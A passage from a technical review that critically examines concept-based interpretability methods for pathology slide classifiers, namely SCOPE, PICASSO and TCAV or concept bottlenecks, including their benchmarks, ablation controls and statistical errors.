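The obvious way to apply this to a slide is to decompose every tile. SCOPE decomposes the pooled slide embedding instead, which works because pooling is a weighted average. Suppose tile $k$ is a sum of term vectors with weights $v_{kj}$ plus a leftover $e_k$. With attention weights $a_k$, the slide embedding is then

$$s=\sum_k a_k h_k=\sum_j\Big(\sum_k a_k v_{kj}\Big)t_j+\sum_k a_k e_k$$

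so each term appears in the slide at its attention-weighted average over the tiles. If a tile with attention 0.75 contains "necrosis" at 0.4 and the only other tile contains none, the slide contains it at 0.3. Subtracting the average image vector doesn't disturb this, because the attention weights sum to 1.

Rescaling and the penalty both disturb it a little. About 25 terms now have to cover a whole slide instead of a single tile, and a pattern confined to tiles with 1% of the attention enters the slide embedding at 1% of its strength, so it can easily drop out. But the method is much faster. For an average slide of 12,040 tiles, Lazard and colleagues estimate that decomposing the pooled embedding takes 5.5 milliseconds on one processor thread, compared with 66.5 seconds for decomposing every tile.

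A linear classifier with weights $c$ and bias $\beta$ then splits into one contribution per term:

$$\ell=\beta+\sum_j u_j\,(c^\top t_j)+c^\top e,\qquad e=s-\sum_j u_j t_j$$

Although a term's weight can't be negative, its contribution is negative if the term has a positive weight and its vector has a negative dot product with the classifier's weights. The last part of the equation is the effect of the residual, which here includes both the shift from centering and rescaling and the error of the sparse fit.

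The contributions and the residual add up to the logit for any choice of terms, even 25 random ones, because the residual contains whatever the terms miss. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the 25 selected terms are right.

To describe a class, SCOPE averages each term's contribution over the training slides. Terms with a positive average describe one class, and terms with a negative average describe the other. The language model GPT-5.2 then writes the description from these terms and their scores.

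### Grading explanations against textbook descriptions

Lazard and colleagues built MorphoRecoveryBench to measure the quality of such descriptions. It consists of seven classification tasks on TCGA slides from six organs. Five tasks separate types of tumor, such as adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma of the lung. The other two predict a molecular property: the basal-like subtype of breast cancer, and microsatellite instability (a defect in DNA repair) in colorectal cancer. For 11 of the classes, they compiled reference descriptions from the literature, and a pathologist edited them. The reference for squamous lung cancer, for example, lists keratinization, squamous pearls and bridges between cells.

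GPT-5.2 also judges each explanation by splitting it into claims and comparing them with the reference. Precision is the share of claims that match a feature in the reference, recall is the share of reference features that appear in the explanation, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Every method in the table uses the same 989 terms. AUC is the area under the ROC curve of the underlying classifier.

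| How the terms are chosen | Mean F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 | – |
| Similarity to each tile, all terms | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Similarity to each tile, top 25 terms | 0.31 | – |
| SpLiCE on each tile | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| SpLiCE on the pooled slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Plain similarity did not differ significantly from random terms (p = 0.58), nor did the two SpLiCE methods differ significantly from each other (p = 0.70). The AUCs in the table differ partly because the tile methods train a classifier on the term scores, while SCOPE explains an ordinary attention model after training. An attention model trained on Virchow2 embeddings without any terms reached an AUC of 0.96, so SCOPE's classifier performs nearly as well.

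An F1 of 0.50 is still modest. SCOPE's mean precision was 0.45, so on average more than half of its claims matched nothing in the reference. Some of these claims may be true but too specific. For example, an explanation of squamous lung cancer that adds necrosis and cell division loses precision if the reference omits them, even if both are common in the slides.

A pathologist graded 47 explanations by the same rules as the judge, and their F1 scores correlated at 0.87. This supports the judge's ranking of methods, but the 47 mix very bad explanations with fairly good ones, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The 11 SCOPE explanations got a mean F1 of 0.44 from the pathologist and 0.52 from the judge. The 12 from tile-level SpLiCE got only 0.26 from the pathologist. That isn't directly comparable with tile-level SpLiCE's benchmark average of 0.47, because the 12 came from a single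 run and the average omits runs in which the classifier gave every slide the same answer. Even so, SCOPE's lead over tile-level SpLiCE is much larger in the pathologist's grades, the only human ones, than in the benchmark averages.

The language model also adds noise. When Lazard and colleagues repeated the writing and judging 20 times on the same contributions, the F1 for a class had a standard deviation of about 0.09, so a difference of 0.1 on one class in one run means little.

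Explanations scored highest for clear-cell kidney cancer, at 0.69. The lowest scores were 0.32 for papillary and chromophobe kidney cancer (one class in the benchmark), 0.38 for bile duct cancer and 0.43 for colorectal cancer with microsatellite instability. The AUC was 0.97 in all three of these tasks, so poor classification can't explain the low scores. For the kidney class, part of the problem may be that the reference begins with the lack of a network of small blood vessels, and a sum of terms with positive weights can't directly express that something is missing.

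All of these slides come from TCGA. Sun and colleagues trained the encoder, PathGen-CLIP-L, on 1.6 million tiles also from TCGA, so it may have learned from some of the slides in the benchmark. Lazard and colleagues do not discuss this possible overlap. Their test on CPTAC, a separate collection, is more informative. They applied the TCGA-trained classifiers to it without retraining. For lung cancer, the AUC was 0.97, and the F1 of the explanations stayed at 0.52 for adenocarcinoma and rose from 0.49 to 0.58 for squamous carcinoma. F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.31 for basal-like breast cancer and from 0.43 to 0.27 for microsatellite instability, although the 0.27 is based on only 73 slides.

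A SCOPE explanation describes a classifier on a particular set of slides. In one breast cancer example, the TCGA text described sheets of large abnormal cells with dense lymphocytes, while the CPTAC text for the same classifier described dead tissue, bacteria and occasional fungal elements. The classifier weights were identical in both collections, so the difference must come from the slides.

### Why similarity fails with a large vocabulary

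Many terms have similar vectors, so a tile that resembles one term also resembles dozens of others. Suppose the vectors for "clear cytoplasm" and "clear nucleus" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and a tile's vector coincides with the one for "clear cytoplasm". Cosine similarity alone gives the tile a score of 1.0 for clear cytoplasm and 0.9 for clear nucleus, even if the nuclei look ordinary. SpLiCE with $\lambda=0.1$ gives weights of 0.9 and 0, because once "clear cytoplasm" accounts for most of the vector, adding "clear nucleus" would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error.

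Lazard and colleagues measured the overlap on kidney tiles. For each of 200 terms, they collected 200 tiles that showed the pattern, according to the caption and a check by GPT-5.2, and 200 whose captions didn't mention it. With plain similarity, the correct term's score separated the two sets with a mean AUC of 0.73, but an average of 83 terms in the vocabulary reached at least 0.65 on the same tiles. A classifier trained on such scores can spread its weights over any of these terms, most of which are wrong.

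SpLiCE cut the number from 83 to 1.9. It also lowered the mean AUC of the correct term to 0.58, which is close to guessing, because it can discard the right term along with the wrong ones. If two term vectors have a similarity of 0.99, and a tile scores 0.78 with the right term and 0.80 with the wrong one, SpLiCE with $\lambda=0.1$ gives the wrong term a weight of 0.70 and the right one a weight of 0. PathGen-CLIP-L does produce such near-identical vectors, for example for "clear nucleus" and "corps ronds", a kind of abnormal skin cell. SCOPE's terms are thus unreliable for a single tile, and the better results for whole classes presumably depend on averaging over many slides.

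The failure of similarity is easy to miss because it barely affects classification accuracy. The similarity method in the table had an AUC of 0.88 even though its terms were no better than random ones. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, which scores a small task-specific vocabulary by similarity, reported AUC and accuracy above 0.9 on two datasets, but such figures don't measure whether the names are correct. With photographs, *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found 76% classification accuracy but 24% concept accuracy on a task with 312 concepts. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced GPT-written descriptions with random words and characters and matched their accuracy.

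### What a fixed vocabulary misses

SCOPE can only report terms on its list. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes the same limit for photographs, where a search can't find a concept that isn't on a fixed list. Bhalla and colleagues had this problem with a list of 15,000 common words and word pairs, which lacked names for many animal species. Adding the class names improved classification considerably.

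Expanding SCOPE's vocabulary from 989 to 3,346 terms from the same videos left its mean F1 at 0.50. Lazard and colleagues then added the terms it lacked from the reference descriptions, which raised mean F1 to 0.55 and recall from 0.60 to 0.68. The largest gain was in liver cell cancer, where seven terms had been missing and F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.72. However, results got worse for four of the 11 classes. Because the added terms came from the same descriptions used for scoring, the average gain shows the effect of the missing terms but does not measure how well SCOPE would do on a task without a known answer.

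A more serious gap for safety is that the vocabulary covers only tissue. The filter removed terms that don't describe morphology, so a scanner's color cast probably has no entry. If a classifier relied on the color cast, SpLiCE would leave the signal in the residual or assign it to nearby tissue terms, and the resulting text would read like ordinary pathology. Attention pooling also discards the arrangement of tiles, so SCOPE can't describe patterns larger than a tile.

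The names also depend on the encoder. With the same vocabulary, Lazard and colleagues obtained an F1 of 0.50 from PathGen-CLIP-L, 0.27 from MUSK and 0.22 from CONCH, although classifiers on all three had an AUC above 0.86. Wording may matter too, as *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) found that changes in the text could lower balanced accuracy by up to 25% in tasks such as detecting metastases.

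### Whether the classifier uses what the text names

MorphoRecoveryBench scores explanations by how well they agree with textbooks. If a classifier relied on a shortcut, a correct explanation would score near zero, while a false one listing the textbook features would score well. Using the benchmark therefore means assuming that accurate classifiers on these tasks use the known morphology. That is plausible for tumor types that pathologists define by appearance, but less so for microsatellite instability, which is labeled using a molecular test.

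Concepts can also be misnamed even when the numbers are right. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes leakage, in which a concept score carries information about the label that is unrelated to the concept's name. In its example, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". A term like "necrosis" could similarly pick up some other property of slides that contain necrosis.

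The contributions SCOPE assigns to terms are attributions, and Lazard and colleagues report no ablation of single terms. Because the classifier is linear, ablating a term in the pooled embedding would only reproduce its contribution. Ablating it in the tile embeddings would be more informative because the attention weights could also change, but it still would not show whether the vector $t_j$ represents the tissue pattern it is named after.

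Bhalla and colleagues tested whether a concept's name matches what it represents, using photographs of faces with independent labels for glasses. They set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero and measured how well a classifier could still detect glasses. Accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy on gender hardly changed, from 0.97 to 0.96. A pathology version could use tiles in which pathologists have marked necrosis, remove the "necrosis" terms, and check whether necrosis becomes harder to detect while other patterns remain detectable.

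The closest SCOPE comes to an intervention is removing the entire residual, the unnamed part of the embedding, so that the prediction comes only from the terms. On TCGA, the mean AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, with larger drops for basal-like breast cancer (0.92 to 0.86) and for the two types of brain tumor (0.93 to 0.87). On CPTAC, it stayed at 0.97 for lung cancer but fell from 0.84 to 0.75 for basal-like breast cancer and from 0.80 to 0.68 for microsatellite instability. In those two CPTAC tasks, the residual carried a good deal of the signal that transferred to new slides. Removing it also shifts the logits, so a decision threshold chosen for the original classifier needs recalibration.

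Keeping an AUC of 0.93 on TCGA doesn't show that the names of the terms matter. The vocabulary has 989 directions in a 768-dimensional space, so an equally large random set might also preserve much of the ranking. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) found that classifiers restricted to concept scores can gain accuracy from random concepts. Bhalla and colleagues compared their word vocabulary with random directions. The words often reconstructed embeddings no better but classified photographs significantly better, which suggests that they do capture meaning. Lazard and colleagues pass random terms through the writing and judging steps but don't report how well a classifier would do on random directions.

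### How much the language model contributes

GPT-5.2 can draw on textbook pathology, so it could fill in features that the terms only suggest. It is prompted to act as an expert histopathologist and summarize the class from the scored terms. The prompt doesn't give the class name, but GPT-5.2 can guess it from a list that includes keratin and bridges between cells.

Some of the output seems to go beyond the list. The vocabulary excludes diagnoses such as carcinoma, but the text for HPV-positive head and neck cancer compares the tissue to basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The comparison most likely came from the language model.

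Such additions can't account for most of the score, because random terms pass through the same writing model and judge and reach only 0.09. Lazard and colleagues also graded the ranked terms before any text was written, using a measure that is higher when relevant terms are near the top. SCOPE scored 0.62 and random terms scored 0.07. This check is only partly independent, because GPT-5.2 decided which terms were relevant. The random baseline could also miss some additions, since a mostly correct list might prompt the writing model to add a missing textbook feature, while random terms give it little to guess from.

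The judge may also inflate the score, because it is instructed to be generous and to accept a well-known clinical correlate of a reference feature as a match. The same model writes and judges, so the two steps can share mistaken associations. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) describes a related problem in question answering, where a model can score well by using its knowledge of pathology language without connecting the answer to the image. Printing the scored terms next to the text would at least let readers see what the writer added.

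### An atlas of unconfirmed hypotheses

Lazard and colleagues also applied SCOPE to 35 molecular classification tasks, most of which have no agreed description of what the tissue should look like. They dropped nine tasks whose classifiers had an AUC of 0.6 or lower and published 34 class descriptions for the other 26, covering eight organs. They call the descriptions unvalidated hypotheses. The weakest remaining classifier, for ARID1A gene mutations in stomach cancer, had an AUC of 0.611, so its description explains predictions that are only slightly better than guessing.

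The entry for HPV in head and neck cancer shows how mixed the results are. Its classifier had an AUC of 0.835. The text for HPV-positive tumors mentions nests of small blue cells and dense lymphocytes, which fits the inflamed group of tumors that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues found. But the text for HPV-negative tumors lists koilocytic change, which it describes in parentheses as an effect of HPV on cells.

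Lazard and colleagues suggest having experts grade the proposed patterns on slides from new patients and testing whether the grades are associated with the molecular label. This would show whether a pattern accompanies the mutation, regardless of what the classifier relied on.

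## PICASSO: switching concepts off in cancer predictors

In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing single concepts, which Lazard and colleagues didn't do with SCOPE. Their method, PICASSO, learns its concepts with a sparse autoencoder. They applied it to models that predict breast cancer metastasis, a gene mutation in lung cancer, and survival. The paper is a preprint from the University of Washington and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, posted in June 2026 before peer review.

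### One dictionary for 32 cancer types

Kim and colleagues trained the autoencoder on more than 120 million tiles from 32 cancer types in TCGA, the public collection that also supplied most of SCOPE's slides. The encoder is a version of Virchow2 that produces 1,280 numbers per tile, half as many as the version Vilars and colleagues used. The dictionary has 40,960 features, 32 times the length of the embedding, and TopK keeps 30 active on each tile. The *Histoscope* autoencoder keeps 250, so a PICASSO tile is much easier to read through.

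About 10,000 of the features, a quarter of the total, are active on more than 0.1% of tiles. The rest are rarer or dead. A rare feature can still be useful, because 0.1% of 120 million tiles is 120,000, and a feature well below that cutoff may mark an uncommon tissue pattern.

The 30 active features explain over 80% of the variance in the embeddings. Kim and colleagues also ran several predictors on the original and reconstructed embeddings and compared the outputs using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The average divergence was below 0.01, and changing a probability from 0.50 to 0.57 gives a divergence of about 0.01. The unexplained variance therefore has little effect on a typical prediction, although an average over 100,000 samples can hide large effects on some of them.

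To survey the dictionary, PICASSO averaged feature activations over the tumor regions of 6,812 slides from 14 cancer types. Related cancers, such as colon and rectal cancer or the two types of brain tumor, had similar profiles. As expected, clear-cell kidney cancer strongly activated a feature for cells with clear cytoplasm. But three of the 15 feature names in the atlas appear twice: "glandular tumor", "tumor in cribriform pattern" and "tumor with fibrosis". Either these names are too coarse, or the autoencoder has split one pattern across two features, in which case a researcher would need to remove both together.

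### Generated images as a way to read a feature

Two pathologists named each feature by describing what the tiles with the highest activation had in common, such as "dense lymphocytes". For subtler features, they then looked at images from a diffusion model called Emb2Img.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can produce a new image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in steps, 100 in this case. Emb2Img is a diffusion model with the architecture of Stable Diffusion v2, but it generates images from Virchow2 embeddings instead of text. To interpret a feature, Kim and colleagues start with the activations of a real tile and raise that feature step by step while holding the others fixed. They decode each version into an embedding, and Emb2Img generates an image of the tissue that the embedding would represent. As they raised the "lymphocyte" feature, the images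 filled up with lymphocytes.

The strongest tiles show when the encoder turns a feature on, while the generated images show what the decoder adds to the embedding, because raising feature $j$ moves the embedding along the feature's direction $d_j$. An ablation depends on this direction, not on what the strongest tiles look like. A generated series also varies a single tile, so the pathologist compares images that should differ in one respect, while real tiles differ in many.

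The drawback is that the pathologist is judging the image generator as well as the feature. An embedding of 1,280 numbers can't specify every pixel, so the generator fills in the rest with what was typical in its training tiles. If lymphocytes usually appear with a certain kind of connective tissue, the generated image may include that tissue even if the feature doesn't encode it.

A setting called guidance also exaggerates the images. At each step, the model estimates the noise once with the embedding, $\epsilon_c$, and once without it, $\epsilon_u$, and combines the two:

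$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_u+6.5\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u)$$

A factor of 1 would use the estimate made with the embedding unchanged. A factor of 6.5 pushes the image much further in the direction set by the embedding. This makes a subtle feature easier to notice, but the image no longer reliably shows the size of the change.

If a researcher raises a feature far enough, the embedding no longer corresponds to any real tissue. The generator will probably still draw something that looks like tissue, because that is all it has learned to draw. Running the generated image back through Virchow2 would show whether the intended feature rose by the intended amount while the others stayed the same. Kim and colleagues report no such check in their main text. They also don't say how many features the two pathologists could name or how often they agreed, so the blind ratings in the *Histoscope* study are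 better evidence that pathologists can read this kind of feature.

### Ranking concepts with integrated gradients

To choose which features to remove, Kim and colleagues ranked them with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. Their baseline is a tile with every feature at zero. If $G(z)$ is the predictor's output for the embedding decoded from the activations $z$, the score of feature $j$ is

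$$\mathrm{IG}_j(z)=z_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial G}{\partial z_j}(\alpha z)\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0, where all features are off, to 1, where they have their actual values. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the score is that average times the feature's activation.

The capped classifier from the first section, whose logit is 2 × min(1, glands + fold) − 1.5, shows why the path matters. The gradient is zero at the slide's actual activations, 1.5 for the glands and 0.5 for the fold. Along the path, the two activations sum to $2\alpha$, so the gradient for each concept is 2 over the first half and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 1, so the scores equal the activations, 1.5 and 0.5.

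The scores add up to 2.0, the difference between the slide's logit of 0.5 and the baseline's logit of −1.5. Integrated gradients always have this property, called completeness. Single ablations don't, and in the same example their effects added up to only half the difference.

Completeness also means that the scores depend on the baseline. When every feature is zero, the decoder returns only its constant term, which may not match the embedding of any real tile. The baseline could instead be the average tile of a healthy lymph node. A feature for ordinary lymphocytes can get a large score against the zero baseline simply because lymph nodes are full of them, but against the healthy-node baseline it would score near zero unless the tile had unusually many or few.

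Kim and colleagues average each feature's scores over all samples to find the features that matter to a predictor overall. A shortcut that affects only a few tiles would rank low by this average, even if it determined the prediction for every one of those tiles.

### Removing five concepts from a metastasis detector

The main test used a model that detects breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. Kim and colleagues trained it on slides from Camelyon16, the dataset in which Tamura and colleagues looked for a single tumor feature. They then took 1,000 tiles that the model classified as tumor and set features to zero in descending order of integrated gradients score. Zeroing the top five flipped more than 80% of the tiles from tumor to normal.

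Five features are a sixth of the 30 active on a tile, so the model's tumor calls do seem to depend on a small part of what the embedding contains. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues compared it with a baseline in which they removed features in random order, but they don't say whether they drew from the whole dictionary or only from the active features. If they drew from all 40,960, five random picks would include an active feature on only about one tile in 270, and the baseline would stay flat whichever features the model relied on.

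Drawing the random features only from the active ones would be fairer, but removing them would still tend to move the embedding less than removing the top-ranked features. Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by its activation, so top-ranked features tend to be strongly active. Suppose a tile has five features with an activation of 4 and 25 with an activation of 1, all with perpendicular directions of length 1. Removing the five strong features moves the embedding by $\sqrt{5\times 16}\approx 8.9$, while removing five of the 30 at random typically moves it by about 4.2. Removing the strong features would therefore flip more tiles' predictions even if only the size of the change mattered.

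A matched control would remove random active features until the embedding had moved as far as it did in the real test. If the remaining features are too weak for that, the control could instead move the embedding the same distance in a random direction. Kim and colleagues don't mention matching the random features for activity. Their result supports the ranking, but it doesn't show how much of the flipping comes from general damage to the embedding.

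The direction of the flips adds to this concern. The model may classify a lymph node tile with most of its content removed as normal because nothing left in it resembles tumor. Removing any content would then shift predictions toward normal, and the experiment would measure only how quickly they shift. Reporting the change in the logit would also help, since a tile at a probability of 0.55 flips after a much smaller change than one at 0.99.

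The test also bypasses the attention pooling, because a tile tested alone always has a weight of 1. On a full slide, removing the same features could shift attention to other tiles, and a single untouched group of tumor cells might keep the slide positive. We therefore can't use the 80% flip rate for single tiles to estimate how many slide diagnoses would change.

The strongest tiles for the top-ranked removed feature showed cords and sheets of large tumor cells with enlarged nuclei and some lymphocytes between them. Those for the second showed a mixture of lymphocytes and tumor cells with darker nuclei, and both kinds of cell became denser in the generated images as the feature's value increased. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes metastases by established signs. That is plausible, but the second feature combines tumor cells with the cells around them, so removing it doesn't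 show which of the two the model uses. The main text also describes only the first two of the five removed features, and the flip rate would look the same if the third were a staining artifact.

Gene measurements support the names of these two features. Kim and colleagues used spatial transcriptomics from 18,582 spots in four lymph node samples with metastatic breast cancer. The first feature correlated most strongly with PIGR (0.49), a gene that epithelial cells use to transport antibodies. Healthy lymph nodes contain little epithelium, so this fits a feature for breast cancer cells that have spread there. The second feature correlated with MS4A1, a standard marker of B cells, and with C2orf72 (0.37), which they call a candidate marker of metastatic breast cancer. However, the study they cite for this is about a different gene, C9orf72, in fat metabolism in the liver. The B-cell marker is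 better evidence because it confirms the lymphocytes the pathologists saw.

### Hobnail cells and EGFR mutations

Pathologists already know which features a model should use to detect metastasis, but predictions of mutations are harder to interpret. Some lung adenocarcinomas have a mutation in EGFR, the gene for a growth factor receptor, and patients with such a mutation may benefit from drugs that block the receptor. Laboratories find the mutation by testing DNA. Slide models can predict it from stained tissue with some accuracy, but it isn't obvious which features they use.

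Kim and colleagues ranked the features of such a model with integrated gradients. The top two both showed hobnail cells, which are tumor cells that bulge into the opening of a gland. Across 530 TCGA patients, the average activation of the first feature had a correlation of 0.189 with EGFR mutation, and that of the second had a correlation of 0.330. The first feature therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in mutation status, and the second for about 11%. With this many patients, the associations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are far too weak to replace a DNA test.

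The correlations also show only that tumors with more of the pattern are more often mutated, which could be true even if the model ignored the pattern. The attribution ranking is the only evidence that the model uses it, because Kim and colleagues report no removal test for EGFR like the one for metastasis. The correlations don't independently confirm that ranking. They come from the same TCGA cohort that supplied the model's training data, and a model trained to predict mutation status in those patients will naturally favor features that correlate with it there.

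The two features named "hobnail" correlated with different genes. In 7,505 spots from two lung cancer patients, the first correlated with immune-related genes such as CXCR4 (0.45), and with EGFR itself at 0.29. The second correlated with ACE2 and PROX1 (both 0.41), which Kim and colleagues group with genes of epithelial differentiation. The generated images fit this difference. Raising the first feature added glands and the connective tissue around them, while raising the second mainly changed the cells lining the glands. "Hobnail" is therefore a reasonable name for the second feature but too narrow for the first. The level of EGFR expression is not the same as a mutation in the gene, and two patients are too few to link either feature to mutated tumors in general.

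The abstract wrongly calls hobnail morphology a "previously unrecognized biomarker" of EGFR mutation. *Correlation between morphology and EGFR mutations in lung adenocarcinomas* (Ninomiya, Hiramatsu and colleagues, *Lung Cancer*, 2009) names the hobnail cell type in its subtitle. A year later, the review *Is the epidermal growth factor receptor status in lung cancers reflected in clinicopathologic features?* listed hobnail cells among the good predictors of EGFR mutation. *Relationship between histopathologic characteristics and epidermal growth factor receptor mutation in lung adenocarcinoma* (2015), a Chinese study of 72 tumors, also found an association between hobnail cells and the mutation.

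*Predicting EGFR mutational status from pathology images using a real-world dataset* (Pao, Biggs and colleagues, 2023) had already reported hobnail cells in a slide model's high-attention tiles. The attention model was trained on tumors from 2,099 patients and reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.870. Pathologists reviewed the 25 highest-attention tiles from each of 49 slides. Where hobnail or columnar cells were the most common type, the model predicted an EGFR mutation more than 1.5 times as often as no mutation, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

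The review by Pao and colleagues also suggests that hobnail cells alone don't determine the model's prediction. The model tended to predict no mutation when they occurred with inflammation and some solid tumor growth, and a mutation when they occurred with scarring and growth along the walls of the air sacs. The inflammation result seems to conflict with the first PICASSO feature, which is associated with both the mutation and immune genes. Both findings rest on small samples, so the conflict may be due to chance. Removing the immune and hobnail features separately, and then together, would show how the PICASSO predictor combines them.

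The hobnail finding is still useful, although the claim that it is new is false. Pathologists described hobnail cells in EGFR-mutant tumors long before anyone trained Virchow2, so rediscovering them tests the method better than proposing a new sign, which couldn't be checked against earlier descriptions. Kim and colleagues say the finding needs validation in independent patients before anyone uses it in care.

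Linking features to genes is also becoming a more general approach. Muench, Thielmann and colleagues (2026) combine a sparse autoencoder with relevance propagation to find which tissue concepts contribute when models predict gene expression directly from stained tissue.

### Adding lymphocytes to the slides of 76 patients

In the last experiment, Kim and colleagues raise features instead of removing them. They present it as a simulation of tumor-infiltrating lymphocyte therapy, in which doctors take T cells from a patient's tumor, multiply them in a laboratory and return them to the patient.

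Kim and colleagues first used sparse logistic regression to find the features that best predicted which of 100,000 tiles contained lymphocytes, as labeled by an existing detector. They checked these candidates with generated images. The number of lymphocyte features is ten in the results section but five in the methods section. They then raised the activations of these features to values of up to 10 in the tumor regions of breast cancer slides from TCGA.

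A survival model scored the slides before and after the change. It divides time into four intervals and predicts the probability that a patient who survives to the start of each interval will die during it. Its concordance index was 0.705, meaning that in about 70% of patient pairs, it gave the higher risk to the patient who died earlier (guessing would give 50%). In the 76 test patients, the predicted risk was significantly lower after the change (Mann–Whitney $U$ = 3,827, p = 4.35 × 10⁻³¹).

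Those two numbers can't both be right. $U$ counts, over all pairs of one original and one altered slide, how often the original has the higher risk. With 76 slides in each group, there are 5,776 pairs, and if the change made no difference, the expected count would be 2,888. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{76\times 76\times 153}{12}}\approx 271$$

so a count of 3,827 is about 3.46 standard deviations above the expected value. That gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.0005. With the same normal approximation, even complete separation of the groups, with every original riskier than every altered slide, would give only about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. A $U$ of 3,827 means the original had the higher risk in 66% of the pairs, which is a moderate shift.

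The test is also wrong for this design because it assumes two independent groups, while each patient is in both, once with the original slide and once with the altered one. A paired test would compare each patient with themselves and might well find a stronger effect. With either test, the p-value describes how consistently one model's output changed. It isn't evidence about patients, because the experiment didn't treat anyone or extend anyone's life.

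The predicted risk changed because of what the survival model had learned from past patients. If women with many lymphocytes in their tumors tended to live longer, the model gives lymphocyte-rich slides a lower risk. Raising the lymphocyte features then lowers the predicted risk, whether or not the lymphocytes contributed to the longer survival.

Suppose 90% of patients with tumor subtype A survive five years, compared with 60% of patients with subtype B. Suppose also that subtype A attracts many lymphocytes, but that they have no effect on the disease. A model trained on these patients would learn to associate lymphocytes with survival. Adding lymphocytes to a subtype B slide would move the model's prediction toward 90%, but the patient's actual chance of survival would still be 60%. Lymphocytes may well help in real breast cancer, but the simulation would give the same result if they didn't.

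The altered slides also only approximate the therapy. Doctors infuse T cells, but Vilars and colleagues found that pathology encoders were barely better than natural-image encoders at tracking T cells and B cells separately, so the "lymphocyte" features may include other immune cells. Adding lymphocytes to a slide doesn't capture the treatment's side effects or the ways a tumor can resist it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such simulations depend on the survival model and can't replace clinical trials, but still describe them as a way to choose which treatments and patient groups to study further. To be used that way, a simulation would first need to predict the outcomes of completed trials.

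The experiment is more useful as a test of the survival model. It suggests that the model treats lymphocytes inside a tumor as a favorable sign, which is worth knowing before anyone relies on its risk scores. Two comparisons would strengthen this evidence. One would raise an equal number of unrelated features by the same amount, to check whether any change of that size in the embeddings lowers the risk score. The other would score the slides after decoding them with no feature changed. The paper describes the control group as the original slides. If their embeddings never went through the autoencoder, part of the drop in risk could come from the reconstruction rather than the lymphocytes.

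## Gleason grading with features named by pathologists

Prostate cancer suits a stricter removal test than PICASSO's because pathologists grade it by tissue shapes that already have names. The Gleason system gives each region of tumor a pattern from 3 to 5, depending on how far the glands have lost their normal shape. In pattern 3, the glands are separate and well formed. In pattern 4, they fuse, lack a clear opening, or become cribriform (a mass of cells with several round holes). In pattern 5, hardly any glands remain, and the tumor cells lie in cords, in solid groups or singly, sometimes with dead tissue in the middle of a group (comedonecrosis).

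The Gleason score of a biopsy combines the most extensive pattern with the highest one, so a tumor that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4. Pathologists then sort the scores into five Grade Groups, from 3 + 3 in group 1 to totals of 9 and 10 in group 5.

Even specialists often disagree about these grades. In *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, Egevad, Swanberg and colleagues (2020) analyzed the grades that 23 leading experts gave to 87 biopsies, chosen to include difficult cases. In 36 of them, fewer than two-thirds of the experts agreed on a grade. The most common dispute, in 13 cases, was whether some glands were poorly formed or the section had only cut through the edge of normal-looking ones. The experts also disagreed about whether to count a small remnant of pattern 3 (eight cases), whether pattern 3 or pattern 4 covered more of the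 tumor (seven cases), and how to grade a small possible area of pattern 5 (six cases).

Pathologists can agree even less about a single feature than about the grade. *Inter-observer variability of cribriform architecture and percent Gleason pattern 4* reports an agreement coefficient of 0.507 for cribriform or intraductal growth (tumor inside existing ducts), compared with 0.626 for Grade Groups, where 1 is perfect agreement. So if cribriform glands are given as the reason for a model's grade, pathologists may disagree about whether those glands are present.

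### Testing a concept chosen in advance

When researchers know which concept they want to test, they don't need to search a dictionary for it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) that builds a direction for the concept from examples. For cribriform glands, a researcher would collect tiles that show them and a set of random tiles, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their embeddings. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. The sensitivity of a prediction to the concept is

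$$S(x)=\nabla h(x)\cdot v$$

where $h(x)$ is the logit for a class, such as pattern 4, and $\nabla h(x)$ is its gradient. The TCAV score is the share of that class's images for which $S$ is positive. Because even a meaningless set of images yields some vector, the method repeats the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and tests whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

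The TCAV score uses only the sign of $S$. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1, and a concept that barely moves the logit can score the same as one that determines it. TCAV also has the usual weakness of gradients, so both concepts in the capped classifier from the first section would score 0.

Another approach is to build a model that has to use the concepts. A concept bottleneck model predicts a fixed list of concepts from the image, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using ten signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Its typical error on the severity scale was 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. Their best bottleneck model for identifying 200 bird species used 112 attributes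 and misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

A doctor who sees that the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can correct the bone spur value and rerun the second step. The change in the prediction shows how much it depended on that value. But Koh and colleagues stress that such an edit changes the concept's value in the model, not in the patient. The edit is also meaningful only to the extent that the model predicts the concept accurately.

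### GleasonXAI

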